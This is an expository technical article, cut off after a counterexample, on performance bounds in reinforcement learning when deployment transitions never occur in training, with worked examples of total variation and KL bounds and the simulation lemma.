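# Support deficiency in reinforcement learning: performance bounds when training never shows some deployment transitions

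## Two environments that differ only in their transitions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Engineers often train the agent in one environment, usually a simulator, and deploy it in another. Support is deficient when something can happen in deployment that never happens in training. For example, a legged robot may learn to walk in a simulator where every floor is hard, then step onto sand and sink, which could never have happened in the simulator. The theory concerns how much reward the agent can lose in this way and what can be guaranteed about the loss in advance. Most earlier work assumed that training covers everything deployment can produce. *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support* (Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta, 2024) was the first paper to name and study the case where it doesn't, for agents that move from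 one environment to another.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. At every step the agent observes the current state s, picks an action a and collects the reward r(s, a). The environment then draws the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give these definitions for finitely many states, with rewards between 0 and 1.

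An agent's policy π gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. To compare policies, we reduce a stream of rewards that may never end to a single number, using a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as a reward now. At γ = 0.9, a reward loses half its weight in about seven steps, and the weights for all steps sum to 1/(1−γ) = 10.

The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards:

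V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

By the Bellman equation, the value of a state is the expected reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The return J(π) is the value at the starting state, or the average value if the start is random. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, no return can exceed 10. Some researchers, including Le Pham Van and colleagues, multiply the return by 1−γ so that the maximum is 1. Their performance figures are then a tenth of J at this γ, which is easy to miss when comparing bounds.

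Occupancy records where a policy spends its time:

d(s, a) = (1−γ) × [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor 1−γ makes the occupancies of all state-action pairs add up to 1. The return is then the average reward under the occupancy, divided by 1−γ. The same policy generally has different occupancies in different environments, because the transitions affect which states it reaches.

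### Source, target and a three-state example

The training environment, or source, has transition probabilities P_src, and the deployment environment, or target, has P_tar. States, actions, rewards, discount factor and starting state are the same in both. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for this kind of transfer, uses the same restriction and calls the setting off-dynamics reinforcement learning. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) also counts differences in sensing, actuation and system design between training and real deployment. Holding everything but the transitions fixed is useful because any change in a policy's return from source to target must then come from the transitions.

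That change is the performance gap, |J_src(π) − J_tar(π)|, for a single policy π. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the reality gap, the difference between the environments themselves, because a policy can be robust to differences that remain. A small performance gap does not show that a policy is good, since a robot that lies motionless and receives no reward in either environment has a gap of zero.

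The smallest example that shows the problem has three states and a single action in each.

| State | Reward per step | Next state in the source | Next state in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | good, always | good with probability 1−δ, bad with probability δ |
| good | 1 | good, always | good, always |
| bad | 0 | bad, always | bad, always |

With γ = 0.9, an agent in "good" collects 1 at every step forever, so V(good) = 10. An agent in "bad" collects 0 forever, so V(bad) = 0. In the source, the agent earns nothing at "start" and moves to "good" one step later, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the target, it reaches "good" only with probability 1−δ, so its return is 0.9 × [(1−δ) × 10 + δ × 0] = 9(1−δ). The performance gap is therefore 9δ. The agent earns 8.1 in the target when δ = 0.1, instead of the 9 it earns in the source, and nothing when δ = 1.

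Each state has only one action, so there is only one policy, and a better learning algorithm could not have helped. Training gives no warning either, because every episode in the source has a return of exactly 9, regardless of δ.

### Support and unseen mass

The support of an environment after a given state and action is the set of next states with non-zero probability. The source has full support for the target when

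P_tar(s′ | s, a) > 0 implies P_src(s′ | s, a) > 0, for every s, a and s′.

Support is deficient when at least one transition is possible in the target but impossible in the source. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes full support and points out that this assumption still allows the source to contain any number of transitions that the target lacks.

Deficiency is a yes-or-no property, and a single transition with a probability of one in a billion is enough to trigger it. The unseen mass measures how much is missing. For a given state and action it is

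u(s, a) = the sum of P_tar(s′ | s, a) over all s′ with P_src(s′ | s, a) = 0.

In the example, u is δ at "start" and 0 in the other two states. Under full support, u is 0 in every state. When states are continuous, as in robotics, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

Removing a possible transition from the target can also create unseen mass, because its probability moves to other outcomes, which may never have occurred in training. Lyu and colleagues build 18 navigation tasks in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze whose layout has changed since training. If the new maze has a wall where the old one had open floor, a robot that pushes forward there stays where it is, an outcome that had probability zero in the old maze. ODRL's "broken" joints, which can turn through only part of their former range, create unseen mass in the same way.

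### Why simulators leave transitions out

Computation is limited, so the builders of a simulator choose what to model. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most robot simulators treat bodies and joints as perfectly rigid, rarely model the battery (whose voltage sags under load and with age), and often omit wear and heat. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of force-based grasping with robot hands, attributes the simplified contact physics of most simulation engines to the need to limit computation. Many such errors only make an outcome too frequent or too rare. *Physical AI* (2026) lists wrong values for mass, inertia and friction among them, with unexpected slip or jamming as symptoms, and recommends replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware to find them. A modelling rule that forbids an outcome is different because the outcome then never occurs in simulation.

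Sand is a clear example. Brown, Treers and Daltorio (2026) explain in *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand* that when a leg pushes into the ground in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, the opposing force grows until the leg stops, so the leg never passes through. Softer contact settings let the foot sink but produce the wrong forces, and with these settings their simulated six-legged robot walked too fast. Tracking every grain would be more accurate, but they give computing times ranging from about a minute to 19 days for comparable scenes.

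In *GM-Loco*, Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how this omission can affect a humanoid robot. They trained one policy with ordinary rigid contact and others with a contact model that lets the feet sink, then tested all of them in a detailed simulation of granular ground at commanded speeds of 1.0 to 2.5 metres per second. The rigid-contact policy completed 98% of runs on basalt, the stiffest material, and 0% on sand. The policies trained with sinking feet completed 100% on both.

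The contrast overstates the effect of missing transitions alone, since the two contact models also produce different forces. Results on a real robot were less uniform. On a dry volleyball court, the rigid-contact policy kept up at speeds of up to 1.0 metre per second, where the sand offers the feet little resistance, and failed above 1.5. On real basalt it fell at every speed, despite its 98% in simulation. Kamohara and colleagues attribute the falls to slippage combined with uneven ground, which suggests that their test simulator also left something out.

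### Missing transitions, unreachable states and small datasets

People say that training "did not cover" a situation in at least three senses, and the remedies differ.

Support deficiency means that a transition that can occur in deployment is impossible in the source environment, so neither more source data nor better exploration can fix it. Chen and colleagues describe the strongest form of access to an environment, a generative model, which lets the learner request a sample from any state and action. A learner with that access to the source could query "start" a million times and would see "good" every time.

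*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as reachable if some sequence of actions leads there with non-zero probability from the training starts, so an agent never arrives at an unreachable state in training. One example is a grid puzzle with a new background colour, since no action changes the background. The rules of movement are the same, but the agent has never been in that state. Agents can sometimes cope with unreachable states. In the paper's experiment, agents that trained on far more of the reachable states solved puzzles in unseen colours, while agents that kept mostly to the best routes did not, apparently because colour was correlated with the correct move on those routes.

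The two problems overlap when source and target share a starting state. Under full support, every path the target can take is also possible in the source, because each step has non-zero probability there. So if only the target can reach a state, some transition on the way must be impossible in the source. In the three-state example, "bad" is such a state. Even if an engineer placed the agent directly in "bad" and it learned that the state gives no reward, it would still not know that "start" can lead there.

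The remaining sense concerns finite datasets. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent receives a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot collect more. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the policy that produced the log never visited a state, the data contain no information about what to do there. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) studies the resulting extrapolation error, which is the error in a learner's value estimates for actions missing from the log. In this sense, the environment allows a transition, but the log lacks it because the old policy avoided it or by chance.

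With more data, a transition that can occur in training is less likely to be missing by chance. A transition with probability 0.01 is absent from 100 independent draws of its state and action about 37% of the time, and from 500 draws about 0.7% of the time. A transition that cannot occur in training is always absent, regardless of the number of draws. If a transition is missing from a log, a learner cannot tell from the log alone whether it is rare or impossible.

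### Two ways to measure the difference

Bounds on the performance gap need a measure of how far P_tar is from P_src for a given state and action. The two most common measures in the literature behave very differently when support is deficient.

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, or equivalently, the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. At "start", the probabilities of "good" and "bad" are 1 and 0 in the source and 1−δ and δ in the target, so the distance is ½ × (δ + δ) = δ. Total variation distance is at most 1, which it reaches when the two distributions have no outcome in common. It is at least the unseen mass, because the event "the next state lies outside the source's support" has probability u(s, a) in the target and 0 in the source.

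The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P_tar from P_src is the expected logarithm of the ratio P_tar/P_src, with the expectation under P_tar. Suppose for a moment that the source did allow "bad", with probability 0.01, and that the target gives it 0.1. With natural logarithms the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144.

If the source's probability is set back to zero, the last term becomes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which is infinite. Chen and colleagues define the divergence only where this cannot happen; the usual convention sets it to infinity everywhere else. *ReFORM* (2026) proves the same fact for distributions over actions by splitting the sum into the part that the second distribution covers and the part that it does not. The reverse divergence, of the source from the target, is finite because every transition possible in the source is also possible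 in the target. It equals −ln(1−δ), which is about 0.105 at δ = 0.1.

The KL divergence of the target from the source is infinite for every δ > 0, even at δ = 10⁻⁹, where the agent loses nine billionths of a unit of return and the total variation distance is one billionth.

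## A performance bound that needs no coverage assumption

The KL divergence can be infinite even when the agent loses almost nothing, so it is a poor starting point for a guarantee under deficient support. A better one is an exact formula for how much a policy's return changes when the transitions change. This formula gives a bound in total variation distance that holds for any supports. Deriving the more familiar KL bound takes one further step, which is useful only if the source covers the target. Rewards below lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

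### The telescoping lemma

Fix a policy π. Let V_src be its value function in the source and d_tar its occupancy in the target. For a state s and an action a, define

G(s, a) is the expected value of V_src(s′) when s′ is drawn from P_tar(· | s, a), minus its expected value when s′ is drawn from P_src(· | s, a).

G is the effect of swapping a single transition: the target supplies the next state, and the source supplies everything after it. The telescoping lemma, also called the simulation lemma, adds up these effects:

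J_tar(π) − J_src(π) = γ/(1−γ) × E[ G(s, a) ], with (s, a) drawn from d_tar.

*Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023) proves the bound by considering an agent that switches from the target environment to the source partway through. Let W_j be the agent's expected return if it makes its first j transitions in the target and all later ones in the source. Then W_0 = J_src, and W_j approaches J_tar as j grows, because W_j and J_tar can differ only in rewards after step j, whose discounted sum is at most γ^(j+1)/(1−γ).

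Now compare W_j with W_(j+1). Both agents reach step j through the target, so they have the same distribution over the state s_j and action a_j and have collected the same expected rewards. They differ only in the next transition, which comes from the source for W_j and from the target for W_(j+1). After it, both continue in the source. Hence

W_(j+1) − W_j = γ^(j+1) × E[ G(s_j, a_j) ], with s_j and a_j reached in the target.

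Adding these equations for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on cancels every intermediate W on the left and leaves J_tar − J_src, which is why the lemma is called telescoping. The right side becomes γ times the discounted sum of the expected G. The occupancy is the same discounted sum multiplied by 1−γ, so dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

In the three-state example, G is zero except at "start", where it is (1−δ) × 10 + δ × 0 − 10 = −10δ. The agent is at "start" only at the first step, so the occupancy there is 1−γ = 0.1. The lemma gives 9 × 0.1 × (−10δ) = −9δ, the loss found earlier by direct calculation.

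The proof never divides by a probability or takes its logarithm. A transition that is impossible in the source contributes its target probability times V_src(s′), like any other. The lemma does need values of V_src at states the agent never reaches in training. In the example, V_src(bad) is 0 because the table specifies what would happen in the source to an agent placed in "bad". Not knowing such values is hardly a problem for an upper bound, since they all lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), but it makes G hard to estimate. An agent trained from "start" has never collected a reward in "bad" and can only guess the value there.

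### Where the lemma comes from

The result comes from the theory of exploration. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002; conference version 1998), Kearns and Singh studied an agent that builds a model of its environment from experience and uses it to plan. They needed to know how accurate the model must be before the agent can trust its plans. Their Simulation Lemma guarantees that every policy's discounted return in the model is within ε of its true return if every transition probability is accurate to within some α of order (ε/(N T G_max))². Here N is the number of states, T is the number of steps that matter under discounting, and G_max is the largest possible return over T steps.

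Their proof separately treats transitions whose true probability is at most β. A path of T steps crosses one of these with probability at most βNT, so all such paths together contribute little to the return. On the remaining paths every transition has probability above β, so an absolute error of α is a relative error of at most α/β. These relative errors multiply along the path, but their combined effect stays small if each is small enough. Setting β = √α balances the two parts. Since α is an absolute error, a transition may have probability zero in one environment and up to α in the other, so the original lemma did not assume coverage either.

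It was also extremely conservative. With the constants from Kearns and Singh's proof, the three-state example at γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1 would need probabilities accurate to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, even though the true gap of 9δ stays within that tolerance until δ reaches about 0.011. The constants did not matter for their goal of showing that the required amount of experience grows only polynomially.

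Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) later stated the exact form for a learned model and the true environment in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*. They compare their proof to one by Kakade and Langford (2002), which expressed the difference between two policies in one environment as a similar sum. Luo and colleagues instead kept the policy fixed and changed the environment.

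### The total variation bound

To turn the lemma into a bound, we need to know how large G, the difference between the averages of V_src under two distributions, can be. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) shows that such a difference is at most the function's range (its largest value minus its smallest) times the total variation distance between the distributions. Subtracting a constant from V_src does not change G, so we can subtract the midpoint of the range. The function's absolute value is then at most half the range, and G is at most that half-range times the summed absolute difference between the two distributions. This sum is twice the total variation distance, so the bound equals the range times the total variation distance.

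With rewards between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Write TV(s, a) for the total variation distance between P_tar and P_src after s and a. Then

|J_tar(π) − J_src(π)| ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × E[ TV(s, a) ], with (s, a) drawn from d_tar.

One factor of 1/(1−γ) is the largest loss in return that a single wrong transition can cause, and the other comes from the number of steps at which a transition can be wrong. Multiplied by γ, they give γ/(1−γ)², which is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99.

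This bound holds for any supports because it depends on the two sets of probabilities only through their differences. If P_src(s′ | s, a) is zero, the absolute difference for that next state is P_tar(s′ | s, a). If source and target have no outcome in common, the distance is 1 and the inequality is still true, but for any γ above one half the bound exceeds the largest possible return and is therefore useless.

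At δ = 0.1 the distance is 0.1 at "start" and zero elsewhere, and the occupancy of "start" is also 0.1. The bound is therefore 90 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9. This equals the true gap because "good" and "bad" have the highest and lowest values possible, so misplaced probability lowers the return as much as it can. If we knew only that the distance is at most 0.1 in every state, we would have to replace the average distance with 0.1, and the bound would be 9, the agent's entire return in the source.

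Even the averaged version is usually loose, because total variation treats every pair of different next states as if their values differed by the maximum possible amount. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room where a television plays static in the background. A simulator without the static predicts the room badly, yet every policy has the same return in the simulator as in the real room. If the simulator always shows a blank screen and the real screen is never blank, the unseen mass is 1 at every step, but the performance gap is 0. G is also 0, so the lemma gives the right answer, and the bound becomes loose only when total variation replaces G. Wasserstein distances can give tighter bounds because they take into account how far apart two states are.

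Constants differ between papers, mostly because of conventions. The bound in *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has an extra factor of 2 because the paper allows rewards from −r_max to r_max, which doubles the range of the value function. Its theorem covers a mixture of source transitions and generated ones. With source transitions alone, the theorem reduces to a bound of the kind above, with no condition on support.

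### The step that needs full support

Many papers state the bound in KL divergence instead. The link is Pinsker's inequality, which holds for any two distributions p and q:

TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p ‖ q) / 2 ),

where KL(p ‖ q) is the divergence of p from q. Apply it in each state with p = P_tar and q = P_src. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

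|J_tar(π) − J_src(π)| ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × √( E[ KL(P_tar ‖ P_src) ] / 2 ), again averaging over d_tar.

Le Pham Van and colleagues give a similar bound for full support. Their constant is twice as large, which allows for rewards of either sign. Their return also includes a factor of 1−γ, so their bound is looser than necessary by a factor of 1/(1−γ).

The derivation first needs full support when it applies Pinsker's inequality. The KL divergence is infinite at any state with unseen mass, as both *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) and *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) note. Pinsker's inequality still holds there, but the upper bound it gives on the total variation distance is infinite. If the policy has any chance of visiting even one such state in the target, the average divergence is infinite too. Le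 Pham Van and colleagues address this by splitting the bound into a region that the source covers and one that it does not.

Total variation distance is symmetric, so we can also apply Pinsker's inequality with KL(P_src ‖ P_tar), which is finite in the three-state example. The bounds at δ = 0.1 are as follows.

| Measure of the difference | Value at "start" | Bound using the average over target occupancy | Bound using the largest value in any state |
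|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| KL of the source from the target | 0.105 | 6.5 | 20.7 |
| KL of the target from the source | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Reversing the divergence makes the bound finite, but at 6.5 it is still about seven times the true gap of 0.9. For scale, no return can exceed 10. Taking the square root in each state before averaging would lower the bound to 2.1. Reversal doesn't work for every case of deficient support, though. If a wall exists only in the target, it removes outcomes that the source allows, and the reversed divergence is infinite.

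KL is still useful. Dann and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a simulator from data, minimises the average KL divergence of the real transitions from the simulated ones, apart from a constant that depends only on the real environment. A KL bound therefore relates the training loss to the performance gap. The drawback is that the bound depends on the square root of the divergence, so the divergence must be very small. At γ = 0.99, keeping the gap below 1 out of a possible 100 requires a total variation distance of about 0.0001, which Pinsker's inequality guarantees only when the divergence is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

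### How small deviations add up

If γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If the total variation distance is also at most 0.01 after every state and action, the bound is 9,900 × 0.01 = 99. The guarantee therefore rules out almost nothing, even though the simulator misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step.

Part of that pessimism is justified. If the unseen mass is 0.01 at every step, an agent has an even chance of meeting a transition it never saw in training within 69 steps, when rewards still count for half their original weight. But the bound also counts some of the performance loss twice, which a coupling argument corrects.

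Run the policy in both environments side by side and let the two runs share their random outcomes as far as possible. Two distributions at total variation distance δ have 1−δ of their probability in common. While the runs are in the same state, we can therefore arrange for them to move to the same next state with probability at least 1−δ. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1−δ)^t. Their rewards at step t can differ only if they have separated, and then by at most 1, so

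gap ≤ Σ γ^t × [1 − (1−δ)^t] = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) = γδ / ( (1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ)) ).

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 this is 0.0099/(0.01 × 0.0199), or about 49.7.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved this result in a more general form that also allows errors in the reward. They measure the overlap between the state distributions in the two environments and show that at least a fraction 1−δ of it remains after each step. The usual recursive proof adds another δ of error at every step, as if runs that have already separated could separate again. With δ = 1%, this total reaches 100% after 100 steps and 200% after 200 steps, although the true probability of separation after 100 steps is at most about 63%.

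| Largest total variation distance at any step | Standard bound, γ = 0.99 | Lobel and Parr's bound, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

Lobel and Parr show that the standard bound is the straight-line approximation to theirs near zero deviation, and that it becomes much looser than theirs once the deviation per step is no longer small compared with 1−γ. The same correction applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. With a 1% deviation per step over 100 steps, the standard bound on the gap is 49.5 and theirs is 36.6.

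Without further assumptions, 49.7 is the smallest possible bound, because Lobel and Parr give two environments whose expected returns differ by that amount. In both, one state gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 0. In the first environment, the agent stays in the rewarding state forever and collects 100. In the second, it moves to the zero-reward state with probability 0.01 at each step, never returns, and collects 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.3. Lobel and Parr observe that this chance of leaving reduces the return as much as lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9801 would.

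If the first environment is the source, this worst case is an instance of deficient support, since the slip is impossible in training. However, the loss is nearly as large when the slip is possible but very rare in training. If the slip has probability 0.0001 in the source and 0.0101 in the target, the gap is still 49.0.

A different kind of deviation is much less harmful. Suppose each step involves a fair coin in the source and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time in the target. The total variation distance is again 0.01, but the KL divergence is only 0.0002. Chen and colleagues exploit the fact that KL divergences add up along a path. If the divergence is at most ρ at every step, that of a whole path of k steps is at most kρ. They average over path lengths according to the discount and apply Pinsker's inequality once, to whole paths, which gives

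gap ≤ √( ργ / (2(1−γ)³) ).

With ρ = 0.0002 and γ = 0.99 the bound is 9.95, against 99 from applying Pinsker's inequality at each step. So a biased coin can cost at most about 10, and a new outcome of the same total variation distance can cost almost 50. The intuition is that one toss says very little about which coin is in use, and the evidence builds up slowly over many tosses, while a single outcome that the source forbids settles the matter at once. Finite KL divergence buys a real improvement in how the guarantee scales with the horizon, and deficient support rules that improvement out. (Dann and colleagues also have a power of 3/2 in place of 2 in their KL bound, but only because their occupancy adds up to 1/(1−γ) instead of 1.)

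Ordinary problems are seldom as bad as the worst case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the simulation-lemma bound with the actual error in the optimal value in a small engine-replacement problem with two mileage states and two actions. A learner estimated the transition probabilities from samples, and the results were averaged over 200 random seeds. With 25 samples per state and action, the error was 0.50 and the bound was 14.0. With 5,000 samples, they were 0.036 and 1.02. The bound shrank at about the same rate as the error but stayed about 28 times as large. Three of the four transition distributions were deterministic, so the learner could misestimate only one.

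### Why the target's states matter

The expectation in the lemma is over the states that the policy visits in the target, because the agent in the proof reaches each swapped transition through the target. Even a large deviation adds nothing to the expectation if it occurs in a state that the policy never visits there. In practice, though, someone still training in the source has not observed these visits, and missing transitions can lead to states that the agent never visits in training.

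A small change to the example shows how much this can hide. Suppose the source's designer assumed that an agent in "bad" recovers and moves to "good" at the next step, while in the target it stays in "bad" forever, as before. Training from "start" gives the same return of 9, since the agent never enters "bad". The target return hasn't changed either, so at δ = 0.1 the gap is still 0.9. But V_src(bad) is now 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the loss has two parts:

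- At "start", the occupancy is 0.1 and G is −0.1, which contributes 9 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.09.
- At "bad", the target occupancy is 0.09 and G is 9 − 10 = −1, which contributes 9 × 0.09 × (−1) = −0.81.

Nine tenths of the loss now comes from a modelling error in a state with zero source occupancy. Averaging G over the states visited in training would give a predicted loss of 0.09.

Swapping the roles of the two environments in the lemma gives a version that does use the source occupancy:

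J_tar(π) − J_src(π) = γ/(1−γ) × E[ G′(s, a) ], with (s, a) drawn from d_src,

where G′ has the same form as G but uses the target's value function, V_tar. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), a study of how to take patients off heart pumps, uses this version to derive a lower bound on the true return from paths simulated in a learned model. In the altered example it gives 9 × 0.1 × (−1) = −0.9, the correct answer, because V_tar(bad) is 0 and already includes the failure to recover. The visits are now known from training, but the values are not. The total variation bound also holds with the source occupancy, since it needs only the range of the values. Its remaining unknown is the target's transition probabilities in the states that the agent visits in training.

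Luo and colleagues designed a learning algorithm to improve a policy using a bound on its gap. Because the bound depends on the policy's visits, each candidate policy required fresh experience in the real environment. They instead collected experience with one reference policy and considered only candidates close to it. Using the reference policy's experience adds an error that grows with the distance between the policies and with (γ/(1−γ))², which is about 9,800 at γ = 0.99.

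Dann and colleagues use a single coverage constant κ for all candidate policies, defined as the smallest number such that no candidate visits any state-action pair more than κ times as often as the pair occurs in the data. Their bound on the gap is proportional to κ, and they state that the guarantee does not hold if the data miss states that a candidate would visit. Because κ depends only on states and actions, a dataset from the target can have a finite κ even when some of its transitions are impossible in the source.

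They also explain why high average accuracy is not enough. A learning algorithm searches for high returns in the simulator, so it tends to find whatever errors inflate them. A simulator with 99% average accuracy may fail at the one transition that a policy learns to use repeatedly. To find such policies, they define a new reinforcement learning problem that keeps the real transitions but uses the simulator's one-step error as the reward. A policy with a high return in this problem spends its time where the simulator is wrong.

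### From one policy's gap to the best achievable return

So far the policy has been fixed, but engineers care more about how much performance they lose by using the best policy from training instead of the best policy for the target. Lobel and Parr bound this loss with a short argument, which Jamieson also uses in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a University of Washington lecture.

Let π_S have the highest return in the source and π_T the highest return in the target, and suppose that every policy's gap is at most ε. Then

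J_tar(π_T) − J_tar(π_S) = [J_tar(π_T) − J_src(π_T)] + [J_src(π_T) − J_src(π_S)] + [J_src(π_S) − J_tar(π_S)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π_S is the best policy in the source, and each of the others is at most ε. So π_S loses at most 2ε in the target compared with the target's best policy.

The factor of 2 is necessary because the source return can be higher than the target return for one policy and lower for another. If ε is 1, for example, policy A could return 5.1 in the source and 4.1 in the target, while policy B returns 5.0 in the source and 6.0 in the target. Training selects A, whose target return is 1.9 below B's.

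A policy can also have a large gap and still be optimal in the target. The three-state example has only one policy, so that policy is the best in the target no matter how far its return falls. Suppose "start" has a second action that leads, in both environments, to a safe state with a reward of 0.8 per step forever. Its return is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The original action has a return of 9 in the source, so training selects it. At δ = 0.1 it still earns 8.1 in the target, so the agent loses nothing by having trained in the source. At δ = 0.3 it earns 6.3, which is 0.9 less than the safe action. The largest gap is then 2.7, and the bound guarantees a loss of at most 5.4, six times the actual loss. In the engine experiment, the learner likewise chose the truly optimal policy in all 200 runs, even with 25 samples and a sizeable error in its values.

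The argument needs a bound on the gap of π_T as well as that of π_S. Testing the trained policy in the target measures only its own gap. π_T cannot be tested because it is not yet known, so the 2ε guarantee starts from a bound on the gap of every policy. With a total variation distance of up to 0.01 at each step and γ = 0.99, Lobel and Parr's bound gives ε = 49.7, which guarantees only that the loss is at most 99.5 out of 100. Lowering that limit to 2 requires a total variation distance of no more than about 0.0001 at every step.

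## Splitting the bound when some target transitions are never seen

The total variation bound combines two kinds of error in one number. Some transitions occur in the source with the wrong probability, and others never occur there. An agent trained in the source learns something about a transition that is too rare there but nothing about one that is absent, so it would help to know how much of the performance gap each kind of error can cause. Le Pham Van and colleagues proposed a bound with a separate term for each. The idea is sound, but the inequality they printed is false, and a correct version follows from the same telescoping lemma.

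### From missing actions to missing transitions

The term "deficient support" comes from research on contextual bandits, which are single-step decision problems. A system receives a context x (such as a user's profile), picks an action a (such as a film to recommend) and collects a reward (a click or nothing). Engineers often want to use old logs to estimate how well a new policy would have done. A standard method, inverse propensity scoring, multiplies each logged reward by π(a | x)/π₀(a | x), the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. If the new policy would show a film ten times as often as the old one did, each logged click on that film counts ten times.

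No weight can correct for an action the old policy never took, because the log contains no reward for that action. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) named this problem in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* and proved that the estimate leaves out exactly the expected reward from the missing actions, as if those actions earned zero. They also defined the support divergence, the average probability that the new policy gives to actions the old policy never took. Unseen mass is the corresponding quantity for transitions.

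In one example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time and earns −1 each time, they account for −0.6 of its average. The log contains none of those actions, so the method estimates the bad policy's reward as −0.1, the same as the good policy's, and a longer log would not help. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the resulting loss can be as large as the range of the rewards times the largest support divergence of any candidate policy.

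Other researchers soon adopted the name. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) uses it for logs collected in batches, where an action may be available in one batch but not the next. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues argued that logged data alone generally cannot remove the bias. They let the learner try the missing actions itself and use the log for the rest. Tran-The and Gupta also wrote the 2024 paper, with a third author, which applied the idea to transitions.

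The conditions for full and deficient support given earlier are Definitions 2 and 4 of that paper. Neither definition refers to a policy, so support can be deficient somewhere that a particular policy never goes. Unsupported transitions are harder to handle than unsupported actions, because a policy chooses its actions but not the environment's response. A bandit policy can avoid every unsupported action, one of the remedies Sachdeva and colleagues studied. An agent in the target can avoid an unseen transition only by avoiding the states and actions that might lead to it, and it must first find out which those are.

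### The proposition and its proof

For each state and action, Proposition 5 divides the next states that are possible in the target into two groups. Shared next states are also possible in the source, and unseen ones are not. With a finite number of states, the proposition says

gap ≤ γ r_max/(1−γ)² × E[ Σ_shared |P_tar − P_src| ] + γ/(1−γ) × E[ Σ_unseen P_tar × |V_src(s′)| ].

Both expectations are over the target occupancy d_tar, and r_max is the largest absolute reward. The first term measures the mismatch on shared next states, and Le Pham Van and colleagues call the second "support deficiency". They state the result for continuous states, where each sum adds one integral per interval of next states.

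Le Pham Van and colleagues omit the proof from the conference version but give it in the appendix of a longer version. The proof begins by using the telescoping lemma to write the gap as γ/(1−γ) times the absolute value of the average of G, the effect of swapping a single transition.

The derivation then splits G by region. A shared next state contributes V_src(s′) × (P_tar − P_src), and an unseen one contributes V_src(s′) × P_tar because its source probability is zero. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so each region can be bounded separately, and then each interval within a region. The last step replaces V_src with its largest possible size, r_max/(1−γ), on the shared intervals only.

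The split is attractive because it keeps V_src in the unseen term. The total variation bound gives every unseen transition the maximum penalty, whereas here the penalty depends on the state the agent lands in.

### Source probability that disappears

The three-state example at δ = 1 violates the inequality. The source always moves from "start" to "good", while the target always moves from "start" to "bad". The unseen term is 0 because the target's only possible next state, "bad", is unseen and has V_src(bad) = 0. The mismatch term is also 0 because the two environments share no next state from "start". They behave identically at "good" and "bad", so those states contribute nothing to the bound. The printed bound is therefore 0, but the true gap is 9.

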